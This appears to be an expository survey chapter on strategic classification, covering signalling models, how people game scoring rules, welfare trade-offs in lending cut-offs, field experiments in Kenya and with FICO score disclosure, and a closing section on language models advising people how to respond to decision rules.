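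Perri (2014), in *Reconsidering Spence*, works out when the benefit of sorting exceeds its cost. There are two jobs. Everyone produces $U$ in the unskilled job. In the skilled job, an able worker produces more, $M$, and a less able one produces less, $L$, perhaps because of costly mistakes. Signalling costs the able only $1/g$ as much as it costs the less able. Perri assumes that competition brings the standard down to the lowest level that separates the two groups. Signalling then raises output by more than it costs if the share of able workers is below

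$$\frac{g(U-L)}{g(U-L)+M-U}.$$

With $M=2$, $U=1$, $L=0.8$ and $g=2$, the threshold is about 29%. Without signalling, the employer puts everyone in whichever job gives the higher average output. With signalling, able workers each spend 0.5 on education and do the skilled job, while the rest do the unskilled job.

| Able workers per hundred | Output without signalling | Output minus education costs with signalling | Able worker's pay without signalling | Able worker's pay minus education cost with signalling |
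|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 105 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 20 | 104 | 110 | 1.04 | 1.50 |
| 50 | 140 | 125 | 1.40 | 1.50 |
| 70 | 164 | 135 | 1.64 | 1.50 |

When able workers are rare, sorting prevents many mistakes and few people need to signal. When half of the workers are able, sorting moves only 50 people out of a job they do slightly worse, which adds 10 to output, while able workers spend 25 on education. Able workers still signal because each of them gains 0.1.

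If 70 of every hundred workers are able, the able workers would be better off unsorted, and Perri argues that signalling would then not occur. In Spence's example with 75% able workers, the average wage is 1.75. If the able began to get an education, anyone without one would soon earn only 1. The less able would then copy any amount of education below 1, so the able would have to get 1 and would have only 1.5 left after paying for it. The able foresee this and don't start. Perri's argument makes it less likely that a market slides into signalling that harms everyone. The argument is less reassuring if employers already treat a missing degree as a sign of low ability, because an able worker who is alone in skipping the degree still earns 1.

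Perri concludes that wasteful signalling is probably not the most likely outcome when sorting brings more than trivial gains. In all twelve of his numerical examples, signalling is wasteful over less than half the range of values for the share of people who are able. We would need to know where real labour markets lie in that range to say how common the waste is. There may also be ways to sort people that use fewer resources. The economist Gary Becker suggested a trial year or a systematic test, although Perri notes that American and some European laws make employers cautious about testing applicants.

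If signalling is going to happen anyway, a tax can make it less wasteful. *The More Abstract the Better?* discusses taxing education that teaches nothing. In Spence's example, a tax of 1 per unit would double the price of education for the less able, so a standard of 0.5 would be enough to deter them. Able workers would spend 0.25 on the education itself instead of 0.5. They would also pay 0.5 in tax, but the government could return that money to the public.

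Widening the gap in difficulty between qualified and unqualified people has a similar effect. *The More Abstract the Better?* reports the economist Preston McAfee's suggestion that impractical subjects may make the best signals, because interpreting long medieval poems might be much harder for people who lack the flexible mind that managers need. An evaluator who wants people to improve would choose the task that teaches them most, but one who wants only information should choose the task with the widest gap, even if it teaches them nothing.

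### When some people are better at gaming

In Spence's model, workers differ in one respect, because the more productive ones also find education easier. In practice, the effort needed to raise a score also depends on things like money for coaching. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) therefore lets people differ in two ways. A person's natural action is what she would do if nobody were scoring her, and her gaming ability is how easily she can go beyond it. As the stakes rise, her score reveals more about her gaming ability and less about her natural action.

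One result is that a new user of a score can harm its existing users. If landlords begin to check a credit score that only banks used before, borrowers have more reason to raise it, and the banks may learn less from it.

Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, ask what an evaluator should do about this. Suppose a college sets scholarships by a test and wants each award to match how well prepared the student is. Her natural mark $\eta$ reflects her preparation. The college gives the observed mark $x$ a weight of $\beta$, so the award is $\beta x$ plus a constant, and she responds by raising her mark to

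$$x=\eta+m\beta\gamma.$$

Here $\gamma$ is her gaming ability and $m$ is how easy the test is for anyone to manipulate. The extra marks come from coaching that leaves her preparation unchanged. When the weight is larger, everyone adds more marks, but students with high gaming ability add the most, so a good mark becomes weaker evidence of preparation.

Frankel and Kartik give an example in which $m$ is 1, natural marks and gaming ability both have a variance of 1, and the two are unrelated. Before students respond, their marks show their preparation exactly, so a college that ignores gaming sets the weight at 1. Students then game to raise their marks, and the weight that best fits the new data is 0.5. If the college adopts that weight, students game less, and the best fit rises to 0.8. If the college keeps adjusting, it settles at about 0.68, where the weight it uses also best fits the data.

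The most accurate policy uses a weight of about 0.59, which is below the fixed point. Lowering the weight slightly from the fixed point hardly worsens the fit, because the fit is best at the fixed point, but it reduces gaming straight away and so makes the marks more informative. The average squared difference between award and preparation is 0.32 at the fixed point and 0.29 at the optimum. At a weight of 1 it is 1.00, no better than giving every student the same award, even if the college corrects the constant for the average amount of gaming.

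The college has to commit to the lower weight. Once students have responded to a weight of 0.59, the weight that best fits the data is 0.74, and a college that switched to it would soon lose the benefit. As with Braverman and Garg's lottery, competition makes the commitment harder to keep, because one college among many can do little to reduce coaching. Frankel and Kartik therefore see a possible role for government or for agreement among evaluators. They also suggest that an evaluator that uses several features should reduce the weight most on those that are easiest to manipulate. A credit score might then rely more on the length of a borrower's credit history and less on how much of her credit limit she is using. A field experiment in Kenya tested rules based on a similar idea.

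Raising the cut-off worked in the example with marks because every applicant could gain the same two marks. When people can gain different amounts, no single correction works for everyone. Under Spence's assumptions, by contrast, a market can reach a fixed point that reveals everyone's quality. At that point, an evaluator who cares only about accuracy gains nothing by committing to a different rule.

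### Adding the cost of manipulation

Frankel and Kartik's evaluator wants accurate awards and does not directly count what students spend on gaming. In one version of their model, a student with gaming ability $\gamma$ who faces a weight of $\beta$ spends $m\beta^2\gamma/2$. If average gaming ability is 2 and $m$ is 1, average spending is $\beta^2$. The table adds this to the average squared error, on the assumption that a unit of each matters equally. In every row, the college sets the constant so that the average award is right.

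| Weight on the mark | Average squared error | Average cost of gaming | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.68, the fixed point | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| 0.59, the most accurate | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| 0.42, the lowest sum | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Adding the costs reduces the best weight on the mark from 0.59 to 0.42, which strengthens the case for underweighting it, as Frankel and Kartik expect. Awards become less accurate, but students as a group benefit because they spend less and the average award is the same in every row. The fixed point stays at 0.68 because a college that keeps refitting its rule ignores what students spend.

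A scoring rule can be perfectly accurate and still cause waste. Suppose every student had a gaming ability of exactly 2. The college could then subtract the same number of marks from everyone, so a weight of 1 would produce perfectly accurate awards, and an evaluator interested only in accuracy would have no reason to choose a lower weight. But students would still spend 1 each on coaching that changed nothing. If the college counted coaching costs as well as error, the best weight would be 0.5, which would reduce their sum from 1 to 0.5.

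The conclusion can reverse if the effort itself is valuable. Frankel and Kartik mention a firm that uses a trial project to decide who gets important tasks, and may also want the work done on the project. Suppose each extra unit of work is worth $v$ to the firm, with the other numbers as in the table. The best weight then satisfies

$$\beta^3+\beta=\frac{1+v}{2}.$$

If $v$ is 1, the best weight is the fixed point, 0.68. The firm should give the result less weight than the data suggest if the work is worth less than 1, and more if it is worth more.

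An evaluator may also want to know about gaming ability. A student's skill at preparing for tests may also help in later courses. Frankel and Kartik show that if the college cares enough about this ability, it should put more weight on the mark than the fixed point does, because stronger incentives reveal more about who has it. In their example with $m=1$ and unrelated traits, this holds when gaming ability makes up more than about 38% of what the college wants to measure.

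## One loan rule judged under different welfare assumptions

Models of strategic effort differ in several assumptions at once, so it is hard to tell which one makes the effort look wasteful or useful. We use an invented lending case to change one assumption at a time.

Suppose applicants' credit scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and everyone who starts at 50 or above will repay. A loan is worth 1 to any applicant. Raising their score by $d$ points costs them $d/20$, so nobody will raise it by more than 20 points. The lender gains 1 from each borrower who repays, loses 1 on each who doesn't, and lends to everyone whose score reaches its cut-off. Unless stated otherwise, amounts are averages over the whole population, including people who get no loan.

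The lender considers a cut-off of 50, which would be right if nobody responded, and a cut-off of 70, which allows for the 20 points that people can add. These correspond to the naive and gaming-proof rules in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*.

### The same effort as gaming and as improvement

If effort changes only the score, a cut-off of 50 leads everyone who starts between 30 and 50 to climb to 50 and take a loan they won't repay. These people are 20% of the population, so the lender earns 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. In all, 70% of people get loans, and the climbers each put in effort worth half a loan on average, so applicants get 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. With a cut-off of 70, everyone who starts between 50 and 70 climbs to 70. Only people who will repay get loans, so the lender earns 0.5 and applicants get 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.

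Total effort is 0.1 in both cases, but unqualified people make the effort at 50 and qualified people make it at 70. The social burden averages effort over only the qualified half of the population, so it rises from 0 at 50 to 0.2 at 70, twice the total effort.

Now suppose that effort makes people able to repay once they reach 50. With a cut-off of 50, the same people climb the same distance at the same cost, but now they repay, and the lender earns 0.7. With a cut-off of 70, nothing changes, because the climbers could already repay and nobody who starts below 50 can reach 70. The lender's better cut-off therefore changes from 70 to 50.

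| People who climb from below 50 | Cut-off | Lender | Applicants | Total | Correct decisions | Social burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None improve | 50 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 80% | 0 |
| Half improve | 50 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 90% | 0 |
| All improve | 50 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 100% | 0 |
| Nobody climbs from below 50 | 70 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 100% | 0.2 |
| Nobody climbs from below 50, with 50 loans per 100 people | 70 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 100% | 0.2 |

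A decision counts as correct here if it matches the person's ability to repay after she responds to the rule. The social burden is smaller under the lower cut-off, by the same amount whether or not people improve. If nobody improves, the two cut-offs give the same total, because each bad loan takes 1 from the lender and gives 1 to the borrower.

### How many people have to improve

If a share $p$ of the people who climb from below 50 truly improve, the lender earns $0.3+0.4p$ with a cut-off of 50. This is more than the 0.5 it earns with a cut-off of 70 only if $p$ exceeds one half. The total for the lender and applicants is $0.9+0.4p$, which is more than the 0.9 from a cut-off of 70 for any $p$ above zero. So when $p$ is between zero and one half, the lender prefers 70 even though 50 gives a larger total. At $p=0.4$, for example, the lender would lose 0.04 by lowering the cut-off to 50, and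 applicants would gain 0.2.

A bad loan usually costs more than a good one earns, since the lender can lose the sum it lent but earns only interest on it. If the loss is $L$, the lender earns more at 50 than at 70 when

$$p>\frac{L}{1+L},$$

and the total is larger at 50 when

$$p>\frac{L-1}{L+1}.$$

The first expression is the break-even chance of repayment. At the lower cut-off, all the extra loans go to the climbers, so the lender wants to make them only if enough climbers will repay.

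| Loss on a bad loan, as a multiple of the gain on a good one | Lender earns more at 50 if more than this share improve | Total is larger at 50 if more than this share improve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0% |
| 4 | 80% | 60% |
| 4.6 | 82% | 64% |
| 10 | 91% | 82% |

*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) simulates American lending in which a bad loan costs 4 or 10 times what a good one earns. The ratio of 4.6 comes from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016), which starts from a credit score of 620, a common American cut-off for loans at good rates. About 18% of people with that score fall seriously behind on at least one account. If lenders just break even at that score, a bad loan costs 82/18, or about 4.6, times what a good one earns.

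The true ratio may be much higher. Hardt, Price and Srebro note that the same score corresponds to only about a 2% chance of default on an individual new loan. If lenders break even at that score, a default costs 49 times what a good loan earns, and 98% of climbers would have to improve before the lender preferred the lower cut-off. A strict rule can therefore be more profitable even when most of the effort it discourages is genuine.

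### When the share who improve depends on the lender

The share who improve also depends on what lenders reward. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) models populations of lenders and borrowers who gradually switch to whatever has worked best. Lenders set either a medium or a high bar. People who can't yet repay either fake their information or improve, which costs five times as much. Lenders with a medium bar accept fakers because they can't detect them. Lenders with a high bar reject fakers, but also reject borrowers who can repay but don't make an extra effort.

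Borrowers in this version always gain more by faking than by improving, so in the long run nobody improves. If half of all borrowers are good and a default costs five times what a good loan earns, every starting point that Couto and colleagues tried ends with all lenders setting the high bar, good borrowers paying to clear it, and everyone else faking. A medium bar can last only if the share of good borrowers exceeds $L/(1+L)$, here 83%. This is the same formula as in the loan example, but the share is now of all applicants instead of only the climbers. Even when 85% of borrowers are good, only 15% of starting points lead to a lasting medium bar.

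The outcome is much better if medium lenders can detect faking. From 96% of starting points, medium lenders then take over the market, good borrowers make no extra effort, and the others improve. Such detection may not be feasible, so Couto and colleagues also model high lenders that tell rejected applicants how to qualify and accept those who then improve. From most starting points, everyone who couldn't repay now improves, but good borrowers still have to make an extra effort. From the rest, the market cycles. Medium lenders become more common, which encourages faking, so lenders become stricter. People then improve, which makes medium lending profitable again.

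### What a loan is worth to someone who defaults

In the loan example, every loan is worth 1 to the borrower, even if she defaults. This has the strange consequence that, when nobody improves, lending to everyone produces a higher total than either cut-off. The lender would break even, applicants would get 1 each, and nobody would need to make any effort, so the total would be 1.0. If a bad loan cost the lender more than 1.2, lending to everyone would no longer beat the cut-off of 70, but the borrower would still appear to gain from a loan she can't repay.

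Liu, Dean and colleagues assume that repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 75 points and that defaulting lowers it by 150. We can apply the same proportion here by supposing that a loan is worth 1 to someone who repays and costs a defaulter 2. People who don't foresee this will climb as before. If none of them improve, applicants as a group get

$$0.5-0.4-0.1=0$$

with a cut-off of 50, compared with 0.4 at 70. In general they get $0.6p$ at 50, so the lower cut-off is better for them only if more than two thirds of the climbers improve. With the lender's loss set back to 1, the lender needs only half of them to improve, so applicants as a group now have more reason than the lender to want the strict rule. Applicants who start between 50 and 70 would still prefer the lower cut-off, since it spares them the effort.

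People who did foresee the harm would not take a loan they couldn't repay. The lender could then leave the cut-off at 50 and make no mistakes, and nobody would have to make an effort.

More lending can also harm borrowers even when they make no strategic effort. Liu, Dean and colleagues applied their figures to the American credit scores that Milli and colleagues used. When a default cost the bank four times what a good loan earned, requiring it to lend to equal shares of Black and white applicants lowered the Black group's average score, because the bank had to lend to many people who were unlikely to repay. The average did not fall when the bank only maximised profit. Nor did the requirement lower it when a default cost ten times what a good loan earned, because the bank then lent to fewer people in both groups. Liu, Dean and colleagues assumed the sizes of the score changes, and also assumed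 that being refused a loan does not affect a person's score.

### A fixed number of loans

Suppose the lender has money for only 50 loans per 100 people. At a cut-off of 50, 70 people would qualify, so the lender must raise the cut-off to 70, where only 50 people do. Everyone who started at 50 or above gets a loan, just as they would have if nobody had responded, but applicants keep 0.4 instead of 0.5.

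The same pattern occurs in contests for university places, where competition can waste effort without changing the ranking. Even if effort could make people able to repay, it wouldn't help here. Nobody who starts below 50 can reach the cut-off, so none of them tries, and the people who do make an effort would have repaid anyway. This lender would benefit from people's ability to improve only if it could find money for more loans.

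### Accuracy as a welfare function

An evaluator might hope to avoid these choices by simply making as many correct decisions as possible. Rosenfeld and Xu argue in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* that this is also a choice of welfare function. They write welfare as

$$\mathbb{E}\left[w(x)\,u(x,y;\pi)\right],$$

where $u$ is what a person with features $x$ and true quality $y$ gets under the policy $\pi$, and $w(x)$ is the weight that a planner gives her. Accuracy is the special case in which $w$ is always 1 and $u$ is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. It assumes that:

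- people benefit from correct predictions about themselves
- everyone benefits in the same way and by the same amount
- the only possible outcomes are a correct and an incorrect prediction
- the prediction directly determines the decision
- everyone has the same weight.

The first three assumptions fit lending poorly. An applicant whom the lender rightly refuses counts as gaining as much as one who gets a loan and repays it. A borrower who spends almost the whole value of her loan to qualify counts the same as one who spends nothing. The fourth assumption fails when money is short, because the lender may have to refuse people it expects to repay.

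The choice of cut-off depends on these assumptions. If 90% of the climbers improve, 98% of decisions are correct at 50 and 100% at 70, so an evaluator that maximises accuracy chooses 70. But if each bad loan loses the lender 1 and each loan is again worth 1 to every borrower, both sides are worse off at 70. The lender earns 0.5 there compared with 0.66 at 50, and applicants get 0.4 compared with 0.6. If all the climbers improve, every cut-off from 50 to 70 is perfectly accurate, so an evaluator that considers only accuracy has no reason to choose 50, even though it produces 20 more good loans per hundred people than 70. The objective in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* provides no reason to choose 50 either, because it allows for improvement but still counts only errors.

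Giving some people more weight would not solve this problem, because every decision is correct at 70 and weighted accuracy is at its maximum there. The evaluator has to change what it counts as a benefit. If the benefit is the value of a loan minus effort, no applicant is worse off at 50 than at 70, and everyone who starts between 30 and 70 is better off. An evaluator that considers only applicants will never prefer 70 to 50, whatever positive weights it gives them.

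Rosenfeld and Xu also describe welfare functions that give more weight to equality. One counts only the worst-off person's benefit, which is zero under either cut-off, so the two cut-offs score equally. Another takes the average benefit and subtracts a penalty for the variance in benefit. That variance is the same among applicants at both cut-offs, about 0.21, so the cut-off of 50 still scores higher.

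The weights matter when some people gain from a rule and others lose. If defaulting harms the borrower and nobody improves, a cut-off of 50 helps people who start between 50 and 70 and harms those who start between 30 and 50. The lender's interests can also conflict with applicants' interests. If nobody improves and each loan is worth 1 to every borrower, a planner should choose 50 over 70 only if it values applicants' gains more than $L$ times as much as the lender's. If $L$ is 4, a gain of 1 to applicants must count for more than a gain of 4 to the lender. Rosenfeld and Xu acknowledge the criticism that such judgements are subjective and require comparing benefits across people.

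### When a correct answer is worth more to some people

Accuracy is a more natural aim when people want advice, such as whether they can afford a loan. Even then, Sadi, Saig and Rosenfeld do not count all correct answers equally in *Welfare-Optimal Classification with Accuracy Auctions*, but weight each by its value $v$ to the person who gets it:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[v\cdot\mathbf{1}\{h(x)=y\}\right].$$

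Here $h(x)$ is the answer that the rule gives, and the indicator is 1 if that answer is right and 0 otherwise.

Only the person herself knows $v$, and she has a reason to exaggerate it. If people don't have to pay for reporting a high value, everyone will report the highest one allowed. All the weights will then be equal, and the evaluator will again be maximising plain accuracy. The proposed remedy is an auction among the people whose records train the rule. Each person states what a correct answer is worth to her, and the evaluator uses these bids as weights. Anyone who gets a correct answer pays the lowest bid that would still have secured it, which is often zero.

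Suppose three borrowers have identical features, so the rule must approve or reject all three. Anna and Ben can afford the loan, and a correct decision is worth 1 to Anna and 2 to Ben. Clara can't afford it, and a correct decision is worth 5 to her. A rule that maximises accuracy approves all three, which is correct for two people and produces a value of 3. A rule that maximises welfare rejects them all, because being correct only for Clara produces a value of 5. Clara pays 3, because any bid above 3 would have outweighed the other two. Bidding more would not change what she pays, and bidding less than 3 would lose her the correct decision. If Ben claimed a value of 5, the rule would approve the loans, but he would have to pay 4 for a decision worth 2 to him.

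Like education in Spence's model, the payment makes exaggeration too expensive to be worthwhile. Unlike Spence's workers, most people in the auction pay nothing. Someone pays only if the rule would have been wrong about her without her bid. In common linear methods, this can happen only very close to the boundary between the two answers. As the number of records grows, each person has less influence on the rule. Sadi, Saig and Rosenfeld prove that, under fairly mild conditions, expected total payments in these methods stay below a fixed limit however many people take part. If the rule instead judges each person by the few records most similar to hers, total payments can grow in proportion to the number of people.

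In the main tests on American census data, no more than about 20 people paid. But the limit depends on how strongly the method discourages the rule from fitting individual records too closely. When one method did this only very weakly, about a fifth of participants paid. The researchers set the values in all these tests based on working hours or income, so the tests don't show how real people would bid.

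The payments benefit everyone who uses the rule later, though those later users pay nothing. Sadi, Saig and Rosenfeld acknowledge that this may be unfair, and that people with little money may be unable to bid what a correct answer is worth to them. Clara, for example, might be unable to pay 3 because she is the one who can't afford the loan. They suggest that whoever runs the system could subsidise the payments.

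## Experiments on how people respond to scoring rules

Most of the models so far make assumptions about how hard it is for people to change a feature and how they respond to a rule. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) measures this difficulty in a field experiment in Kenya, then tests a scoring rule that allows for it.

### Measuring the cost of changing a feature

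The experiment imitated "digital credit", small loans that lenders grant after software analyses how an applicant uses her phone. In 2018, about 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding. Borrowers have good reason to study these systems. One fraudster spent months using 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's formula, then took $30,000 in a day.

Björkegren and colleagues recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, who installed an app that recorded over 1,000 features of their phone use, such as how many calls they made and how often they charged the battery. Because financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, the app instead paid people according to how closely their phone use resembled that of a certain type of person, such as a high earner.

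Before testing any such rule, the researchers had to find out how easily people could change each feature. In some weeks participants received a fixed payment whatever they did, which showed how they normally used their phones. In other weeks the app offered each person a randomly chosen incentive for one behaviour. Most were rewards, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call, but a few were penalties.

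The researchers assumed that the cost of changing a behaviour rises with the square of the change. If someone normally does something $\underline{x}$ times a week, and doing it $x$ times costs her $\tfrac{c}{2}(x-\underline{x})^2$, then a reward of $\beta$ each time leads her to choose

$$x^*=\underline{x}+\frac{\beta}{c}.$$

$c$ can be estimated from the random rewards, because a behaviour that responds strongly to a small reward must be easy to change. For sending texts, the estimate was 0.035 cents per text squared, so a reward of one cent per text would lead a typical participant to send about 29 more texts a week. The same reward per call would produce only about two more outgoing calls, or one more incoming call. Complicated features, such as how much a person's texting varies from day to day, were much harder to change than simple counts.

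Under this cost formula, effort offsets half of what people gain by responding. A participant would earn 29 cents from the 29 extra texts, but her effort would offset about 14 cents of that. This effort is a net loss to society unless the texts have some value of their own.

People also differed in how easily they could change their behaviour, as Frankel and Kartik assume in their model of gaming ability. Participants who described their technical skills as advanced found it about 9% easier than others did, but observable traits like this did not explain most of the variation. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th.

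The assumption about costs held up reasonably well. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight's 2026 appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* shows that behaviour changed roughly in proportion to the reward, although people seemed to respond less to penalties. But the researchers also treated the cost of each behaviour as separate from the others, because their data were too noisy to estimate most of the links between them. Some links probably exist, since rewarding missed incoming calls also led people to send more texts, perhaps to ask friends to ring them.

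### Secret and disclosed rules

In the last weeks of the experiment, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if it classified them as, for instance, high earners. The researchers randomly varied the trait, the kind of rule and how much they told participants about it. Some participants learned only which trait the app rewarded. Others also saw the formula and could use a calculator to work out what any change in their behaviour would earn them.

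The standard rules came from LASSO, a common statistical method that selects a few useful predictors and reduces their weights. LASSO rules are fitted as if people will behave as they did in the training data. The adjusted rules were fitted to minimise the error after people responded, using the measured costs to predict each person's response. Fitting them was therefore an empirical version of the evaluator's problem in the standard model.

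The standard rule for income added 0.63 cents for each outgoing call and 0.07 for each text received, and subtracted 0.40 for each text sent. The adjusted rule still added 0.54 cents for each outgoing call but subtracted only 0.11 for each text sent. It gave no weight to texts received, but subtracted 0.12 for each text sent or received in the evening, a count that people found somewhat harder to change.

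The table shows the average results for all the traits. The error is the root-mean-square gap between what the app paid people and what it should have paid them given their actual traits, so large gaps count more than small ones.

| | Standard rule | Adjusted rule |
|---|---|---|
| Error when the rule was secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Error when the rule was disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |
| Error the cost model predicted under disclosure | $7.78 | $4.02 |

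Disclosure raised the error of the standard rules by 23% and that of the adjusted rules by about 11%. An evaluator that switched from secret standard rules to disclosed adjusted ones would see its error rise by only 9.3%.

When the rules were disclosed, the adjusted rules' error was 11% lower than the standard rules' error, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. For income alone, the adjusted rule also did better, but there were fewer than a hundred observations for each disclosed rule, so the difference could easily have been due to chance. When the rules were secret, the adjusted and standard rules had similar errors.

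The loss from disclosure is less certain than the advantage of the adjusted rules, and estimates of it from the same experiment have changed between versions of the study. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports a loss of 23% for standard rules and about 8% for adjusted ones, while *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2023) reports 17% and 6%. The 2026 appendix also includes an analysis of only those people whom the app had never paid for the particular behaviours in the rule they faced. Disclosure didn't increase the error in this group, although the errors under secrecy were estimated very imprecisely. The adjusted rules still did about 12% better than the standard ones under disclosure.

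The researchers also chose traits partly because the two methods produced different rules for them. This made differences between the methods easier to detect, but Björkegren and colleagues acknowledge that such traits may be more sensitive to manipulation than randomly chosen ones. Phone use also predicted some traits poorly. It explained less than 3% of the variation in income, so even if nobody had gamed the rule, its error would have been only about 1% smaller than if the app had paid everyone the same amount.

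Simulations using the measured costs tested two other common defences against gaming. One is to leave out every feature that people can easily change. This sometimes made predictions worse, because a feature can be easy to change and still contain useful information. The other is to keep refitting the rule to the latest data. This did nearly as well as the adjusted rule after about four rounds, but then began to do worse. For predictions of intelligence, further refitting eventually produced larger errors than never refitting.

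### Less gaming, but no test of improvement

The adjusted rules were designed to minimise only the evaluator's error, but the adjusted income rule would also have saved participants some effort. Based on the estimated costs, a typical participant who knew the standard income rule would send about 11 fewer texts a week and make one more call, which would cost her about 2.7 cents' worth of effort. Under the adjusted rule, her effort would cost about 0.6 cents, because that rule gives less weight to the behaviour that is easiest to change.

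An evaluator that only wants accuracy will not always spare people effort in this way because, as in Frankel and Kartik's model, it can correct for gaming if everyone is equally good at it. Björkegren and colleagues noted in 2020 that a firm may be satisfied when everyone spends effort on gaming a test, while someone concerned with social welfare may not be. Their method can include a term for people's costs, but the rules they tested in Kenya left it out.

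The experiment can't show whether people would use a scoring rule to improve themselves. The researchers recorded each person's traits before the final stage, from a survey or an early week of phone use, so making more calls to look like a high earner did not change the income on record. The model in the 2020 version explicitly excludes behaviour that affects the outcome, such as studying for an exam. Any change in behaviour therefore counted as manipulation, which could benefit the evaluator only if people who found it easier to manipulate also differed in the trait being predicted.

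The experiment is therefore strong evidence for part of the first account of strategic effort. When people know a rule based on loose proxies, many respond to it, and the evaluator's decisions become less accurate. To test whether effort can also be useful, we need a setting where the behaviour that raises the score matters in itself.

### Showing borrowers their credit scores

Paying bills on time is the largest component of the American FICO credit score, at 35%, and is also close to what lenders want to know. In *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?*, Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman (2019) tested whether people pay more reliably after seeing their score.

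The experiment involved 406,994 customers of Sallie Mae, an American student lender. In June 2015, the company began showing all its customers their FICO scores on its website, along with two main reasons for each score. It randomly chose about 90% of the borrowers in the experiment to receive emails about the service and sent none to the rest. Most of this group received an email every quarter for two years telling them that an updated score was available. For privacy reasons, the emails did not contain the score.

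Over the first year, 21% of the emailed group looked at their score on the site, compared with 12% of the others. At the end of that year, 17.5% of the borrowers without emails had been at least 30 days late on some account in the previous six months. In the emailed group, that share was 0.7 percentage points lower, a 4% reduction, and the average credit score was 0.7 points higher.

These averages include the large majority who never looked at their scores. If the emails worked only by getting more people to look, looking reduced a borrower's chance of a late payment by about 9 percentage points and raised her score by about 8 points. But the emails might also have reminded people to pay their bills. To test this, the researchers stopped emailing a separate group of 37,393 borrowers after three quarters. A year later, this group's finances were no different from those of borrowers who still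 received emails, so repeated reminders probably weren't the main cause.

A survey suggests another explanation, though only 3,511 people answered it, less than 1% of those invited. A year into the experiment, borrowers in the emailed group were less likely than the others to overestimate their scores, but they knew no more about which actions improve a score. Learning that their scores were lower than they thought may have been enough to make some of them more careful.

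The emails had by far the largest effect on borrowers who started with scores between 600 and 638, whose rate of late payment fell by 3.2 percentage points. Borrowers with even lower scores changed much less. Many of them were already more than 90 days behind on an account, and knowing their score did not give them the money to pay off old debts.

Whether this counts as improvement depends on how we define true quality. If it means paying current bills on time, these borrowers improved. Their lenders got their money sooner and the borrowers avoided late fees, so both sides probably gained. Paying on time is different from opening a credit line just to raise a score, the behaviour that concerned Milli and colleagues. The emails may have encouraged a little of that too, since slightly more borrowers in the emailed group had a credit card or similar account. However, the difference was no longer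 significant once the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested.

If true quality means being a safer borrower in the long run, the evidence is weaker. The effect on late payments was largest after 12 to 15 months and was no longer statistically significant after two years. The increase in scores lasted longer, but this doesn't show that people were still paying more reliably. A late payment stays on an American credit record for years, so avoiding one keeps helping the score even if the borrower later returns to old habits.

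The experiment also didn't introduce a new scoring rule or change an existing one. Both groups had the same reasons to want a good score, and the emails only made one group more aware of their scores. The experiment therefore measured the effect of feedback, not how much effort people would make if lenders raised their cut-offs. The researchers didn't measure what people gave up to pay on time either, and a borrower who skipped a restaurant meal would look the same in the credit records as one who put off a visit to the dentist.

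### People who misjudge a rule

People can respond only to what they think a rule rewards. In Kenya, participants who did not see the formula tended to guess wrong. When the rule was secret, 39% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction the rule rewarded, compared with 75% when participants knew the formula. Many of these changes were too small to distinguish from chance, but when the rule was secret, more of the clear changes went in the wrong direction than in the right one.

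This weakens the case for secrecy as a way to save effort. Secrecy kept the evaluator's decisions more accurate on average, but some people may still have made an effort to change their behaviour and gained nothing or even lost money. The standard model leaves out this waste because it assumes that everyone knows the rule.

People can also misjudge a rule that they have seen. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) model people who misperceive how much weight each feature has, and so put too much effort into some features and too little into others. The paper's user studies supported the hypothesis that people respond to algorithms with this bias.

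Suppose an applicant has ten hours to raise her score and needs 5.5 more points to be accepted. Each hour spent on one feature adds 0.6 points, and each hour on another adds 0.4. Her best response is to spend all ten hours on the first, which gains her 6 points. If she thinks the two features matter equally and splits her time evenly between them, she gains only 5 and is rejected.

Her mistake helps the evaluator if she was unqualified and her effort was gaming. But if she was qualified and needed the extra points only because the evaluator had raised its cut-off to keep out people who game, the evaluator loses a good applicant and she has spent ten hours for nothing. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh prove that biased responses can leave the evaluator either better or worse off than exact best responses would.

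Explaining the weights more clearly would therefore not always help the evaluator. It would help qualified people pass a threshold that the evaluator had set with gaming in mind, but it would help unqualified people pass it too. If effort leads to real improvement, the conflict largely disappears, because the evaluator also gains when people put their time where the rule rewards it most.

### Advice from language models

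Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers have tried using language models to simulate how people would respond. In *How Strategic Agents Respond*, Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025) described people with various backgrounds to several models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and asked how each person should respond to a decision rule for hiring, loans, school admissions, personal income or public assistance. They compared the language models' advice with the best responses from existing theoretical models.

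In most settings, following the advice would have moved people's scores and qualifications in the same direction as the theoretical best response. The commercial models' suggestions consistently helped but usually produced less than the largest possible gain. They also varied more from person to person and tended to spread effort more evenly across features. In the example above, an applicant following such advice might spend some of her ten hours on each feature, when only the first is worth her time.

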